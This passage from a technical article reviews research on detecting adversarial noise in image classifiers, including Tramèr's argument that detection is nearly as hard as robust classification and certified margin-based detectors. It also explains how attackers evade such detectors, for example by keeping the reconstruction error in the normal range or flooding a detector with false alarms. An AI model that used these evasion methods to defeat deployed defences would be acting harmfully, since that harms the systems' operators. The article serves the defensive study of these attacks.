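These findings apply only partly to the detection of adversarial noise, because the attacker's goal is reversed. MagNet and similar detectors use a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack, so they would be more likely to flag the pictures that Demchenko and colleagues altered to raise that error. To evade such a detector, an attacker would have to use the same noise to fool the classifier and keep the error low, which is harder.

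But the attacker only has to keep the reconstruction error within the wide range found in harmless pictures, not make it unusually low. The experiments don't test this, but it seems feasible because they show that faint noise can change the error a great deal. They also suggest that someone could abuse a noise detector by adding error-raising noise to many otherwise harmless pictures, overwhelming the defender with false alarms.

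### Ten detectors and a general argument

The broader case against detection began with Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, others used statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the classifier. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. An attacker who knew which detector was in use could evade any of the ten.

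Two of these results matter especially for similarity checks. Detectors that worked directly on pixel values failed against strong attacks, and did worst on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Blurring with a 3 by 3 average undid 80% of the attacks that barely fooled the classifier, but once the attacker accounted for the blur, they needed no more noise than before.

Breaking ten detectors doesn't prove that another will fail, but Tramèr (2021) gives a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels a clean image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either labels it correctly or raises an alarm. Tramèr shows how to turn this system into a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 without raising an alarm.

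The new classifier runs the detector on the suspect image. If the detector raises no alarm, the classifier uses the label. If it does, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the suspect image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the clean image, which is within ε/2 of the suspect image. Any other image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the suspect image, so it is within ε of the clean one. Every image the detector accepts within that distance has the correct label.

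For example, a detector that reliably caught all noise of up to 8 grey levels could be turned into a classifier that resisted all noise of up to 4. This classifier would be too slow to use in practice, because it would have to search all those images. Tramèr argues that it would still be a surprising achievement, because lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power.

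He used this result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at a noise level where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, which probably explains the inflated results.

The argument has several conditions:

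- The detector must handle every possible attack within ε. Catching most attacks from a particular program is a weaker claim, and the argument doesn't apply to it.
- The measure of distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measures of noise do, but the size of a patch does not, so the proof doesn't cover patch attacks.
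- The detector must decide from the suspect image alone. A defender with a trusted original has extra information, so the argument doesn't rule out checks like the one by Sayyafzadeh and colleagues. A self-made reference adds no information from outside the suspect image, so the argument does apply to it.

### Later work on the limits of detection

Tramèr's definition doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting an altered image, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a penalty for rejection that depends on the size of the change. This seems sensible for photographs, because nearly every harmless copy differs a little from its original, and a detector that rejected them all would be useless.

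*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every classification task a computer can learn with limited resources has at least one of the following: an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, or a defence that holds against every attacker with much less computing power than the defender. "Much less" means roughly the square root, so an attacker or defender that can perform a million operations would face opponents limited to about a thousand. The defence may flag suspicious inputs as well as classify them. The proof doesn't show which of these exists for photographs.

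Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, show that a detector can come with a guarantee if the defender accepts more false alarms. They use the margin, the gap between the classifier's highest score and its second highest. On the clean image, the correct label is ahead. Noise of limited size can change the gap between two labels only so much, so a wrong label can't get far ahead:

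margin of the attack image ≤ c · L · ε

Here ε is the maximum size of the noise, L is the most the classifier's output can change per unit of change in the image, and c is a constant. A detector that flags every image with a margin at or below this limit catches every successful attack within ε, however the attacker made it. The detector also flags every harmless image with a margin that small.

Nobody can calculate a useful L for most ordinary classifiers, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each image, and the guarantee then covers only some of the attacks. On ImageNet, one of their detectors caught every attack they tried at ε = 0.1, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. Here ε is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, FGSM noise of one grey level on a 224 by 224 colour image has an ε of about 1.5, fifteen times their limit.

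On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, a detector for an ordinary classifier flagged 93.6% of harmless images. Training the classifier on adversarial examples cut that rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks. This fits Tramèr's argument, since the detector improved when the classifier became more robust.

### What a weak check can still do

A check can be useful without stopping every attacker, since it may still catch careless ones or force informed ones to use more noise.

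There is good evidence that simple detectors catch careless attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that two of the ten detectors they tested caught nearly all FGSM images of handwritten digits. A third caught 96% of the images from FGSM and another simple attack, with a false positive rate below 1%. The video detector by Abhulimhen and colleagues caught 94.3% of FGSM frames at ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, and 99.8% at ε = 0.2. But a careless attacker can also run a stronger attack. Against one on CIFAR-10, the two detectors that had caught nearly all the FGSM digits caught 70% of the images only at a false positive rate of 40%.

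How much extra noise an informed attacker needs varies widely. Evading the blur took no extra noise. Evading the two detectors that had caught nearly all the FGSM digits took about 10% more noise on handwritten digits and less than 5% more on CIFAR-10. The most effective of the ten detectors switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers stay the same. Evading it took about five times as much noise on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see the noise. Bonnet and colleagues also had to add noise to hide their attacks from detectors based on neighbouring pixels.

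The stronger noise needed to evade the random check could make a similarity check more useful as a second line of defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise was about 5 grey levels per pixel value, compared with about 1 before. When noise is faint, making it five times as strong lowers both correlation and SSIM about 25 times as much, so a defender with a trusted original could detect it much more easily. With a processed copy, the noise's MSE of about 25 would still be small compared with the ordinary differences between harmless images. None of these studies tested the two checks together.

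Attackers also do worse when they don't know which system they face. The noise that Kim and colleagues made for 12 known classifiers fooled the contest organisers' classifiers 90% of the time, but those of other participants only 58% of the time. The team also could not find noise of at most 2 grey levels that worked both on the whole picture and after a system cropped it to the face. However, keeping a detector's settings secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner evaded the random check on handwritten digits 90% of the time without access to the exact model, and 98% with 15% more noise.
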